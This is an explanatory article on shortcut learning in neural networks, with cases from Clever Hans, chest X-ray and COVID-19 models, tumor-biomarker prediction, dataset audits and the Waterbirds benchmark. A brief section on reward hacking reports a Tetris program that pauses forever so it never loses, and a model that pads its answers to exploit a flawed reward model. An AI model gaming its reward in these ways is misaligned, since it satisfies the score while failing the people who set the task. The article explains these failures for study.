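# Spurious correlations and shortcut learning in neural networks, and why limited feedback leaves them in place

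## What a shortcut is and what kind of feedback can remove it

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model gets right answers by using a feature its makers did not intend it to use. Such a model does well in training and on tests that resemble the training data, but fails when the feature no longer predicts the right answer. The standard illustration is a horse named Hans, which Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission of 13, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none.

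The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1907), compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. When asked to read numerals off cards, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the card and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 right, against 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew the result. Trials with large blinders showed that Hans relied on sight. He answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when he could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could.

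Pfungst saw that the questioner leaned forward to watch the hoof and, when the count reached the expected number, jerked his head very slightly upward without noticing. Hans began tapping at the lean and stopped at the jerk. Pfungst found that the cue worked even when the questioner turned his back on the horse, though some retellings, including *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), put it in the face. In a further series, he gave cues that did not match the sum. He asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this sort gave similar results.

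Pfungst reconstructed how years of honest teaching had produced this behavior, and he considered his account probable. Von Osten taught with wooden pins, the balls of a counting frame and spoken number words, and rewarded right answers with bread and carrots. The pins, balls and words changed from one exercise to the next, but he moved his body the same way at the last tap each time. Because von Osten knew the answers to his own questions, Hans would have earned the same rewards whether he counted or watched for the movement.

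### From the horse to the classifier

A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can end up in the same position. Developers usually train it by *empirical risk minimization*, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average error, or loss, over examples labeled with the right answers. The loss doesn't measure how the model reaches an answer. If most photographs of cows in the training set show grass, the model can lower its average loss nearly as much by associating grass with cows as by recognizing the animal.

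*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, uses Hans for the same comparison and represents current usage. Its formal section gives each training example an input x, a label y and a spurious attribute a, such as the grass. A *spurious correlation* is the association between y and a in the training data, where the same attribute can also occur with other labels. The word "spurious" is slightly misleading because the association is real, since cows do stand on grass more often than on beaches. It counts as spurious because it tends to change when the data come from somewhere else, whereas the animal's appearance still indicates a cow. A stable property like this is the *intended feature* (many papers say "core" or "causal" feature), and a *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on the spurious correlation instead.

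A cow on a beach is a *conflicting example*, because the shortcut and the intended feature predict different labels. An *out-of-distribution test* uses data from different conditions than the training data, and it exposes a shortcut if the change breaks the spurious link. To measure *worst-group accuracy*, researchers divide the test examples into groups by both label and spurious attribute (cows on grass, cows elsewhere, camels on sand, camels elsewhere), compute the accuracy in each group and report the lowest.

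The idea had many names before "shortcut" became common. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, collected work on "dataset bias", "covariate shift" and the "Clever Hans effect", among others, and argued that these were symptoms of one problem. They also described rats that seemed to distinguish fine shades of color in a maze, despite poor color vision, but were smelling the paint. The names still varied in 2026, when the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* set out to unify work that goes under "shortcut learning", "simplicity bias", "Clever Hans" and the names of two training methods. Ye and colleagues use "shortcut learning" for the model's behavior and "simplicity bias" for one of its causes, the tendency of gradient training to learn easily computed features first.

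### Overfitting and reward hacking are different failures

A model overfits when it gets the training examples right but fails on new examples from the same source. Developers routinely catch this by testing the model on a random part of the data held out from training. A model that relies on a shortcut passes that test, because a random split puts the same spurious correlation in both the training and test data.

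Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the experimenters broke the link between shape and location, because it had learned to use location. At least three rules would have passed the held-out test: classifying by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). No amount of further testing on pictures from the same source could have distinguished these rules. Geirhos and colleagues add that which rule counts as "intended" depends on the observer. People expect shape to matter, but nothing in the training pictures indicates that it should.

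The network's design also contributed to the result. Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network, which treats each position in the picture separately. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere, could not have taken the location shortcut. Sometimes the design matters more than the data. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes models for spotting unusual inputs that flagged the right cases for the wrong reasons, mainly because their structure kept them from detecting the relevant features, however much data they had.

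Reward hacking is a different problem from shortcut learning. In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a number, the reward, for how well it did. One Tetris program learned to pause the game so that it would never lose. The feedback was at fault because it gave a good score to behavior that nobody wanted, on the same games the program trained on. More games of the same kind would not have helped, and the designers would have had to change the reward. With a shortcut, every label or reward in training may be correct, as von Osten's carrots were, and the problem is in the cases that training left out.

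Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking, the exploitation of loopholes in a reward function, as a form of shortcut learning. That is fair under a broad definition, but a narrower one that separates the two is more helpful for choosing a remedy. The two failures can also occur in sequence. A network that learns from correct human judgments to score long answers highly has learned a shortcut. If a second model trains on those scores and pads its answers, it is exploiting a flawed reward.

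### A worked example

Take 100 pictures, 50 of stars and 50 of moons, and suppose first that every star is in a "star corner" and every moon is in a "moon corner". The shape rule and the location rule both make no errors, so lowering the average error doesn't favor either one. Which rule the network learns then depends on its design and on simplicity bias.

Suppose we now move 3 of the stars into moon corners and 2 of the moons into star corners. The shape rule still makes no errors, while the location rule gets 5 pictures in 100 wrong. Switching from location to shape would therefore reduce error by 5 percentage points, but a large network can get the same reduction by keeping the location rule and memorizing the five exceptions.

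| Rule | Training error, no conflicting pictures | Training error, 5 in 100 conflicting | Error on new pictures from the same source as the 5-in-100 set | Error when location is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Location | 0% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Location, with the five exceptions memorized | does not apply | 0% | 5% | 50% |

The memorizing network combines a shortcut with a little overfitting. It has perfect training accuracy and 95% accuracy on a held-out test, and a developer could easily attribute the missing 5% to hard pictures. But its worst-group accuracy is 0%, because the location rule is wrong on every new star in a moon corner. A reliable worst-group figure, though, requires many more conflicting pictures than an ordinary random test set of this size would hold. With only 2 moons in star corners, for example, that group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50%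 or 100%.

Enlarging the data set does not by itself change the share of conflicting pictures. Ten thousand pictures from the same source would contain about 500 conflicting ones, which are harder to memorize than five, but the location rule would still get 5% of the pictures wrong. If the source contains no conflicting pictures, a larger sample from it won't either. Geirhos and colleagues argued more generally in 2020 that large real-world data sets usually still hold many opportunities for shortcuts, because systematic biases remain despite the data's volume and variety.

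Conflicting cases are often rarer than five in 100. Suppose they make up 1 in 1,000 of the cases a model handles, and a reviewer checks 100 cases picked at random. The chance that none of the 100 is a conflicting case is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so about nine in ten reviewers would find nothing wrong with a model that relied entirely on the shortcut.

To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one conflicting case, the reviewer needs n checks such that 0.999^n is at most 0.05. That gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000. Even then, the checks can only detect the shortcut, and only weakly, because they include three conflicting cases on average. If the reviewer also marks 1% of cases wrongly, there will be about 30 mistakes, which make three real failures hard to pick out.

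Deliberate search needs far fewer cases than random sampling. Pfungst ran 26 trials in which the cue and the right answer disagreed. If such cases occurred at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a random sample would need about 26,000 cases to supply as many. Pfungst could design his trials because he had already noticed the head movement, and a developer who doesn't suspect the shortcut can't do that. Such tests also have to separate the two features cleanly. Von Osten at first agreed only to blinders that were too small. In 39 of 108 trials with them, nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Counting the doubtful trials as "not seen", as von Osten did, would have made it look as if Hans didn't need visual signs.

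### Kinds of feedback

Feedback can help remove a shortcut only if it would have been different had the model used the intended feature. The kinds of feedback that meet this condition differ in how much work they take to collect.

*Labels* give the right answer for each example. A label on a conflicting example is direct evidence against the shortcut, which gets that example wrong. Labels on all other examples support both rules equally, so even a million of them provide no evidence for one rule over the other.

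*Group labels* also record the suspect attribute, for instance "star, in a moon corner". With them, a developer can find the rare groups and give them more weight, or train on the error of the worst group instead of the average, a method Ye and colleagues describe as Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization). In the worked example, the location rule has an average error of 5% but a worst-group error of 100%. But somebody has to suspect the attribute in advance and then annotate it, which often takes expert knowledge, and a model that loses one shortcut this way may come to depend on another that nobody annotated. Deleting the suspect feature from the input is not a reliable alternative. Amazon built a hiring tool that favored men, and according to Geirhos and colleagues, removing applicants' names would not have fixed it, because the model could infer gender from other details, such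 as the names of women's colleges.

A *scalar reward*, such as the carrot, is a single number given for an action or a sequence of actions. It grades the result but doesn't identify the feature that led to it. An agent rewarded for reaching a coin that is always at the right-hand end can learn to run right. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

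*Preferences* are judgments about which of two outputs is better. Developers train language models on these judgments directly, or use them to train a *reward model*, a network that scores outputs, and then train the language model on its scores. Each judgment holds at most one bit of information, and the two outputs usually differ in many ways. If the more accurate answer is also longer, the judgment fits "accurate is better" and "longer is better" equally well. The conflicting example here is a pair in which the better answer is shorter.

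*Descriptions in words* can name the feature outright, such as "ignore the background and look at the bird." In principle, one sentence could replace many conflicting examples, even where the training data contain none. But a person must have noticed the shortcut, and some procedure must turn the sentence into a change in the model's decision rule, because a sentence, unlike a label, does not enter the training loss directly.

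"Text-only" feedback can mean feedback that consists of words or feedback from a judge who sees only text, and the two are easily confused. A radiologist who studies a scan and dictates a comment on a model's report gives feedback in words but has also seen the image. A rater who reads a question about a photograph and the model's answer, then clicks "good" without opening the photograph, has seen only text and writes no words.

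More ratings from that rater will not solve the problem. Suppose the photograph shows a green banana, the question asks for its color, and the model answers "yellow" because bananas usually are. This is a conflicting example to anyone who can see the photograph. The rater cannot see it, so the answer seems sensible and the rater approves it, which counts in favor of the shortcut.

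## Medical scans: models that read the hospital or a related finding

Developers of medical image models often pool scans from several hospitals to get more examples. If a disease is common at one hospital and rare at another, anything in the image that identifies the hospital also predicts the disease. A network can then lower its training error by telling the hospitals apart, even if every diagnosis in the data is correct. Such a network does use the image, unlike language models that answer questions about scans they never received, but it may use parts unrelated to the illness.

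### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied this with chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network at Indiana University. The share of X-rays labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labels were also more liberal, because the software that extracted them from radiologists' reports counted a case as positive if the report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

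The team trained a convolutional network on combined X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai and measured its *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

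On the Mount Sinai test images alone, however, the same model had an AUC of 0.805, and on the NIH images alone it had 0.733. It did better on the combined set because that set includes pairs of patients from different hospitals. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. If we pair a random pneumonia case with a random other X-ray, then roughly 73% of the time the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other X-ray is from the NIH. A rule that always ranks Mount Sinai higher gets these pairs right. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and these ties count as half right. A rule that uses only the hospital therefore has an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test set.

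The difference would matter in a clinic. With the threshold set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, the model wrongly flagged 29% of the pneumonia-free X-rays in the combined test and 77% of those in Indiana. The Indiana AUC is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because the set had only 39 cases of pneumonia. Pooling made the test result far too optimistic for any single hospital, but it did not clearly make the model worse in Indiana, where networks trained at just one of the hospitals reached AUCs of only 0.725 and 0.756.

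To check whether an X-ray reveals where it was taken, the team trained another network to name the hospital. It was right on 99.95% of NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. Heatmaps of the regions that influenced its predictions highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Masking the token would not have solved the problem. When the team divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

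Using data from only one hospital does not rule out shortcuts either. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colors, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8% in the emergency department), so a model could use differences between the scanners to help predict it.

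Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the spurious correlation. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing each hospital's share of the cases. The second column of the table comes from applying the calculation above to the rates.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC of a rule that uses only the hospital | Model's AUC, same two hospitals | Model's AUC, Indiana |
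|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model trained on equal rates had the worst result at the training hospitals and the best one in Indiana. Equalizing the rates required a record of where each X-ray came from but no new diagnoses, and it meant leaving out most of the available images. It also doesn't remove cues that vary within a hospital, such as the scanner.

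### COVID-19 models with no conflicting examples

Early COVID-19 models had a more extreme version of the problem. Several groups took all their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and all their COVID-free X-rays from another, so every systematic difference between the sources matched the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a data set of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Its 408 positive images came from an online collection of figures from scientific papers and other web sources, and its negative images came from the same NIH collection that Zech and colleagues used.

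Networks trained on this set did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. The researchers also trained networks on the Valencia data, where they expected fewer shortcuts because the same team had published both the positive and the negative images. These networks also did well on Valencia test images and poorly on the first set. The Valencia negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, in a different period, so staff may have taken the two groups of images differently.

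DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks had the same gap, so model size did not explain it. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in task between the two datasets was an unlikely cause.

They then looked for the cues with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the left/right markers, arrows, image edges and shoulders. The team also trained generative adversarial networks to alter COVID-free X-rays so they looked like ones from the COVID-19 set, and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but also added or removed markers and changed the image borders.

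Neither method proves that the classifier depends on a marker, so the researchers intervened, as Pfungst had done with the horse. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million, and the positive image's fell by a factor of about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect.

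Some shortcuts also carried over to the new hospitals. Networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well on images from other hospitals as on images from the hospitals they were trained on. If either feature is linked to COVID-19 in both sets of images, a model that uses it will pass a test on the outside images. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of the disease.

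Giving rare groups more weight cannot repair such a data set, because it has no COVID-19 X-rays from the negative source, so developers need new images. Later work suggests that careful collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a search of four COVID-19 collections for two cues, sharpness and contrast. Both cues separated the classes in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but neither did in the three collections that medical professionals curated. That result doesn't cover other cues, such as markers or positioning.

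### Predicting one tumor marker through another

A shortcut can also be a real medical finding that tends to occur alongside the one developers want the model to detect. Oncologists often need to know a tumor's *biomarkers*, such as whether it has a certain mutation, to choose a drug. Identifying them normally requires a separate laboratory test, so many groups have trained networks to predict biomarkers from the stained tissue slides that pathologists already examine. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of work published through March 2026, covers 110 studies on cancers of the digestive system and liver alone.

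A team led by Fayyaz Minhas at the University of Warwick examined such models in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, March 2026), using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. One of the paper's main examples is BRAF, a gene mutated in some colorectal tumors. BRAF mutations often occur with *microsatellite instability* (MSI), in which faulty DNA repair makes short repeated stretches of DNA unstable. A network can therefore predict a BRAF mutation by detecting the visible effects of MSI. But the two call for different drugs. High MSI predicts a response to immunotherapy, while a BRAF mutation is a target for drugs that block the BRAF protein, as the team explains in its replies to reviewers (*Peer Review File*, *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2026).

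An ordinary held-out test doesn't reveal this shortcut. Suppose 150 of a hospital's 1,000 colorectal tumors have high MSI. Of those 150, 60 have a BRAF mutation, as do 40 of the other 850. A model that detects only MSI gives a high score to 60 of the 100 mutated tumors and a low score to 810 of the 900 unmutated ones, for an AUC of 0.75. New patients from the same hospital will have the same mix, so the model will get about 0.75 again.

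*Stratifying* means splitting the test set by the suspect feature and measuring performance within each part, or stratum. This model gives every tumor in the high-MSI stratum the same high score, so its AUC there is 0.5. Its AUC is also 0.5 in the other stratum, where the scores are again identical. A model that detected the mutation itself would still rank the tumors correctly within both strata. Measuring the pneumonia model's performance at each hospital separately was also stratification, with the hospital as the suspect feature.

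The Warwick team found that AUC fell substantially when it tested BRAF predictions within MSI strata and when it tested MSI predictions within BRAF strata. Its replies give exact figures for other markers. For mutations in the gene TP53 in endometrial cancer, one model's AUC was 0.86 on all tumors and 0.77 on high-grade tumors, whose cells look very abnormal under the microscope. On a separate collection of patients, where the link between grade and mutation was different, its AUCs were 0.74 and 0.60. In breast cancer, the AUC for TP53 dropped from 0.84 to about 0.73 when the team trained and tested models within single grades.

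An older type of model did even worse on TP53. Its AUC for high-grade endometrial tumors was 0.70 in the original collection and 0.36 in the separate one, which is worse than guessing. The team attributes this to the changed link with grade. That link can't fully explain the result, because a model that used only the recorded grade would get 0.5 among tumors of the same grade. Either the model used finer visual features whose link to the mutation had reversed, or there were few enough tumors for chance to affect the result.

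A lower AUC within a stratum doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. Tumors of the same grade look more alike, which makes the task harder for any model, and a model trained on one grade has fewer examples to learn from. One reviewer asked whether the small number of training samples in each subgroup could explain the results. The team ran further experiments, including one with features from TITAN, a large model pretrained on 330,000 slides paired with pathology reports, and one with a network that predicted all the biomarkers together. Performance still fell within strata. When the team repeated the breast cancer test on White patients only, to rule out demographic differences, the AUC for estrogen receptor status fell from 0.85 overall to 0.66 in grade 1 tumors. These checks make it unlikely that one type of network or the mix of patients caused the drop, but they don't fully show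 how much of it came from a shortcut and how much from a harder task.

According to TU Dresden (2025), a colorectal model that predicts many biomarkers at once matched and partly outperformed models built for single biomarkers. But a researcher on the project said that it recognizes shared visual patterns and does not identify each genetic change independently.

The Warwick team also compared the networks with a much simpler predictor, the grade a pathologist had already assigned. On some tasks, the networks scored just over 80% and grade alone scored around 75%, according to Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk “Shortcut Learning”*. The article calls these accuracy scores, but the study's main measure is AUC, so they may not be percentages of patients classified correctly. Either way, grade alone achieved most of the networks' score. The 5-point difference doesn't measure how much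 the networks learned about the biomarker itself. A network could reach 80% mostly by detecting grade, or by detecting visible effects of the biomarker and ignoring grade. Testing it on patients with the same grade would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Ranking suspect features before training

Stratifying works only if somebody has thought of the right feature to split by. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026) introduced G-AUDIT, a method that helps with this by ranking every attribute recorded with a data set before anyone trains a diagnostic model.

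G-AUDIT gives each attribute two scores. *Utility* is how much knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y. It is computed as mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y|A), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, for example, H(Y) is about 0.48 bits, and knowing the hospital removes about 0.16 bits, or a third. G-AUDIT also adjusts this number for chance.

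*Detectability* is how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. G-AUDIT trains a network to predict the attribute, such as the year the image was taken, and scores its predictions on images held out from training. If the disease itself changes the image, G-AUDIT trains separate networks for diseased and healthy cases, so that they can't infer the attribute from signs of the disease. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high. For example, a hospital's name in a spreadsheet could predict the disease perfectly but would be harmless if nothing in the image revealed the hospital.

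Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a public set of 25,331 skin images, where the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

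The top three attributes describe the picture, not the patient. Height and width probably matter because they indicate the camera or clinic. Resizing every image to the same dimensions before the audit did not remove this cue, because a network could still recover the original size.

To estimate what seemingly small utility scores of about 0.05 could mean in practice, the team added an artificial watermark to the images, linked it to the diagnosis with varying strength, trained models, and tested them on images where the link was reversed. At the strength measured for the top three attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since the watermark is fully visible and the correlation flips completely, and it does not show that any actual skin cancer model loses that much.

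*Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) tested an earlier version of the method more directly, by comparing its results with hundreds of trained models, and reported that it reliably identified nearly invisible artifacts. Both versions can rank only attributes that somebody recorded. If Mount Sinai had not noted which department took each X-ray, an audit could not have listed the department as a risk. A high score doesn't prove that an attribute is a shortcut, because a real symptom would also predict the disease and show up in the image, so a medical expert has to decide which it is.

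### The feedback a hospital would need

A hospital that installs the pooled pneumonia model would use it on patients from one place, so the cue that separated Mount Sinai from the NIH would no longer help, and the model would perform worse than its reported results. Doctors would see some false alarms and missed cases, but they would expect those from any model. To measure the drop, they would need confirmed diagnoses for a sample that includes patients the model called healthy, because following up only the patients it flags would not reveal the cases it missed. That sample would need to be large at Indiana's pneumonia rate, where 3,807 X-rays included only 39 cases, or about one in 100.

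Even a clear drop in performance can have more than one possible cause. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of X-rays from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set it was developed with and 0.67 on the other, which included X-rays taken up to almost a year later. A shortcut could explain the drop, but so could changes in the patients or the disease.

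To find the cause, the hospital needs to break down its results by features such as scanner, department, tumor grade and other biomarkers. It also needs enough conflicting examples, which in the invented colorectal example are the 90 tumors with high MSI and no BRAF mutation and the 40 with the mutation but without high MSI. A laboratory that routinely runs both tests already has these cases on file, so the feedback would require little more than an analysis of old records. The same records could supply group labels for retraining. A hospital that tests for BRAF alone has correct labels for every patient but can't tell which patients are the conflicting examples.

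Some shortcuts come from standard medical practice and exist at nearly every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network trained to detect collapsed lungs may learn to detect the tubes. Such a model could pass tests at many outside hospitals and then miss collapsed lungs in patients arriving at an emergency department, who don't have a tube yet. Feedback would reveal this only if it included patients scanned before treatment.

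### When a correlated cue is useful

A cue can be useful without causing the label. Staff use portable scanners for sicker patients, so a portable X-ray is evidence of a higher risk of pneumonia as long as the hospital keeps its routines. A model that finds BRAF mutations through MSI could save money for a research team choosing which stored tumor samples to test first. The Warwick team accepts uses like these, including *triage*, in which staff use the model to prioritize patients for laboratory tests and base treatment on the test results. In the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning*, Minhas said that the tools should not replace molecular testing until evaluation standards are stricter.

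The benefit also depends on what doctors already know. If a pathologist has graded the tumor, a model that mostly detects grade adds little, however stable the correlation. A stable correlation may also help on average without helping every group of patients. If the hospital in the invented example sent only the 150 high-MSI tumors for BRAF testing, it would find 60 of the 100 mutations with 15% of the tests needed to check every tumor. The 40 patients it missed would all have tumors without high MSI, and it would keep missing patients in that group as long as the correlation held.

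## Waterbirds: a classifier that learns the background

The researchers who tested the pneumonia and COVID-19 models had to work out afterward which cues the models might be using. A constructed data set avoids this problem because its makers choose the cue and record it for every picture. Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), has become a standard test of this kind. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, about 95% of the birds of each type are on the matching background.

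The counts below come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023). Developers use the validation pictures to choose *hyperparameters*, which are settings that training does not learn, such as how long to train.

| Group | Training pictures | Share of training set | Validation pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 |
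| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 |

Of the 4,795 training pictures, 240 are conflicting examples: 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on each background so they could measure accuracy in the rare groups reliably.

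The classifier was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. After further training on Waterbirds by empirical risk minimization, it reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures in every group. On test pictures, its average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training set, was 97.3%, and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. A classifier that used only the background would average 95% and have a worst-group accuracy of 0%, so this network was using the bird to some extent. The average barely reflects the failure, because a 40% error rate among waterbirds on land adds only about half a percentage point to the average error.

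### Why training settles on the background

Lowering the average error should eventually favor the bird, since the background gives the wrong answer on 240 training pictures and the bird on none, but the network learns the background sooner. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) recorded a ResNet-50's output scores for landbirds on land every few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set), using the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The background's scores leveled off much earlier than the bird's. This order fits Sagawa and colleagues' results after a single epoch, when average accuracy was already 93.8% but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what a classifier that used only the background would get.

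Fazla and Hashemi also derived a condition for when this happens, β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where α is the share of examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label, and β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature. The factor 2α − 1 appears because conflicting examples cancel some of the agreeing ones. On Waterbirds this factor is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the background only has to be about 1.1 times as strong as the bird for the network to learn it faster at first. The proof covers simple synthetic data and a simplified account of training, and does not establish how to measure "strength" in a photograph.

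Once the network classifies most pictures correctly from the background, those pictures have little further effect on training. The usual loss for a two-way classifier is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is positive for a right answer and grows with the network's confidence in that answer. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to m, 1/(1 + e^m), determines how strongly a picture affects training. For example, in a set of 100 pictures, 95 might have backgrounds that match the bird and 5 backgrounds that conflict with it. At the start every margin is 0, so each picture's gradient has size 0.5, and the sizes add up to 50.

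If the network then learns the background until the margin is 3 on agreeing pictures and −3 on conflicting ones, the pull of each agreeing picture drops to 0.047 and that of each conflicting picture rises to 0.953. The 95 agreeing pictures now pull toward the background with a total of 4.5 and the five conflicting ones pull away from it with 4.8, so the network's reliance on the background hardly changes any more. All 100 pictures still pull toward using the bird, but their combined pull is 9.3, less than a fifth of what it was, and over half of it comes from the five conflicting pictures.

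As with the stars and moons, a large network can remove even that remaining pull by memorizing the five pictures. The 100% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues measured are what memorization would produce. But memorization isn't the original cause of the preference, which remained when they made memorization harder with a strong penalty on large weights. Ordinary training then got only 35.7% of the worst group right in training and 21.3% in testing, because the network could no longer fit every picture and kept its average accuracy high by misclassifying most of the rare group.

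### A proof for a two-layer network

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of this account for a small network with artificial data. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called XOR ("exclusive or"). Neither number predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number, the shortcut, equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples and its opposite in the rest. The other numbers are random noise.

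The network has one hidden layer, and stochastic gradient descent trains both layers together, using a new random batch of examples at each step. In a very short opening phase, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow too, but from a much smaller start, and by the end of this phase the network classifies typical inputs by the shortcut alone. For most of the remaining training, the shrinking loss on agreeing examples increasingly slows the growth of the shortcut weights and also suppresses the growth of the XOR weights.

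According to the theorem, final accuracy is, with high probability, at least 1 − d^(−C) on agreeing examples and at most d^(−C) on conflicting ones, where C is a constant. As the input length d grows, the error therefore approaches 0% in the majority group and 100% in the minority group. This happens after about as many examples as such a network needs to learn XOR without a shortcut. Because every batch is new, the network cannot memorize exceptions, which shows that a network can come to rely on a shortcut without memorization.

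The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so conflicting examples become vanishingly rare as d grows. In Waterbirds they are a fixed 5%. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation instead of a full proof. In simulations with 100-number inputs, the network learned XOR if λ was large enough and eventually classified both groups correctly, but it also kept the shortcut.

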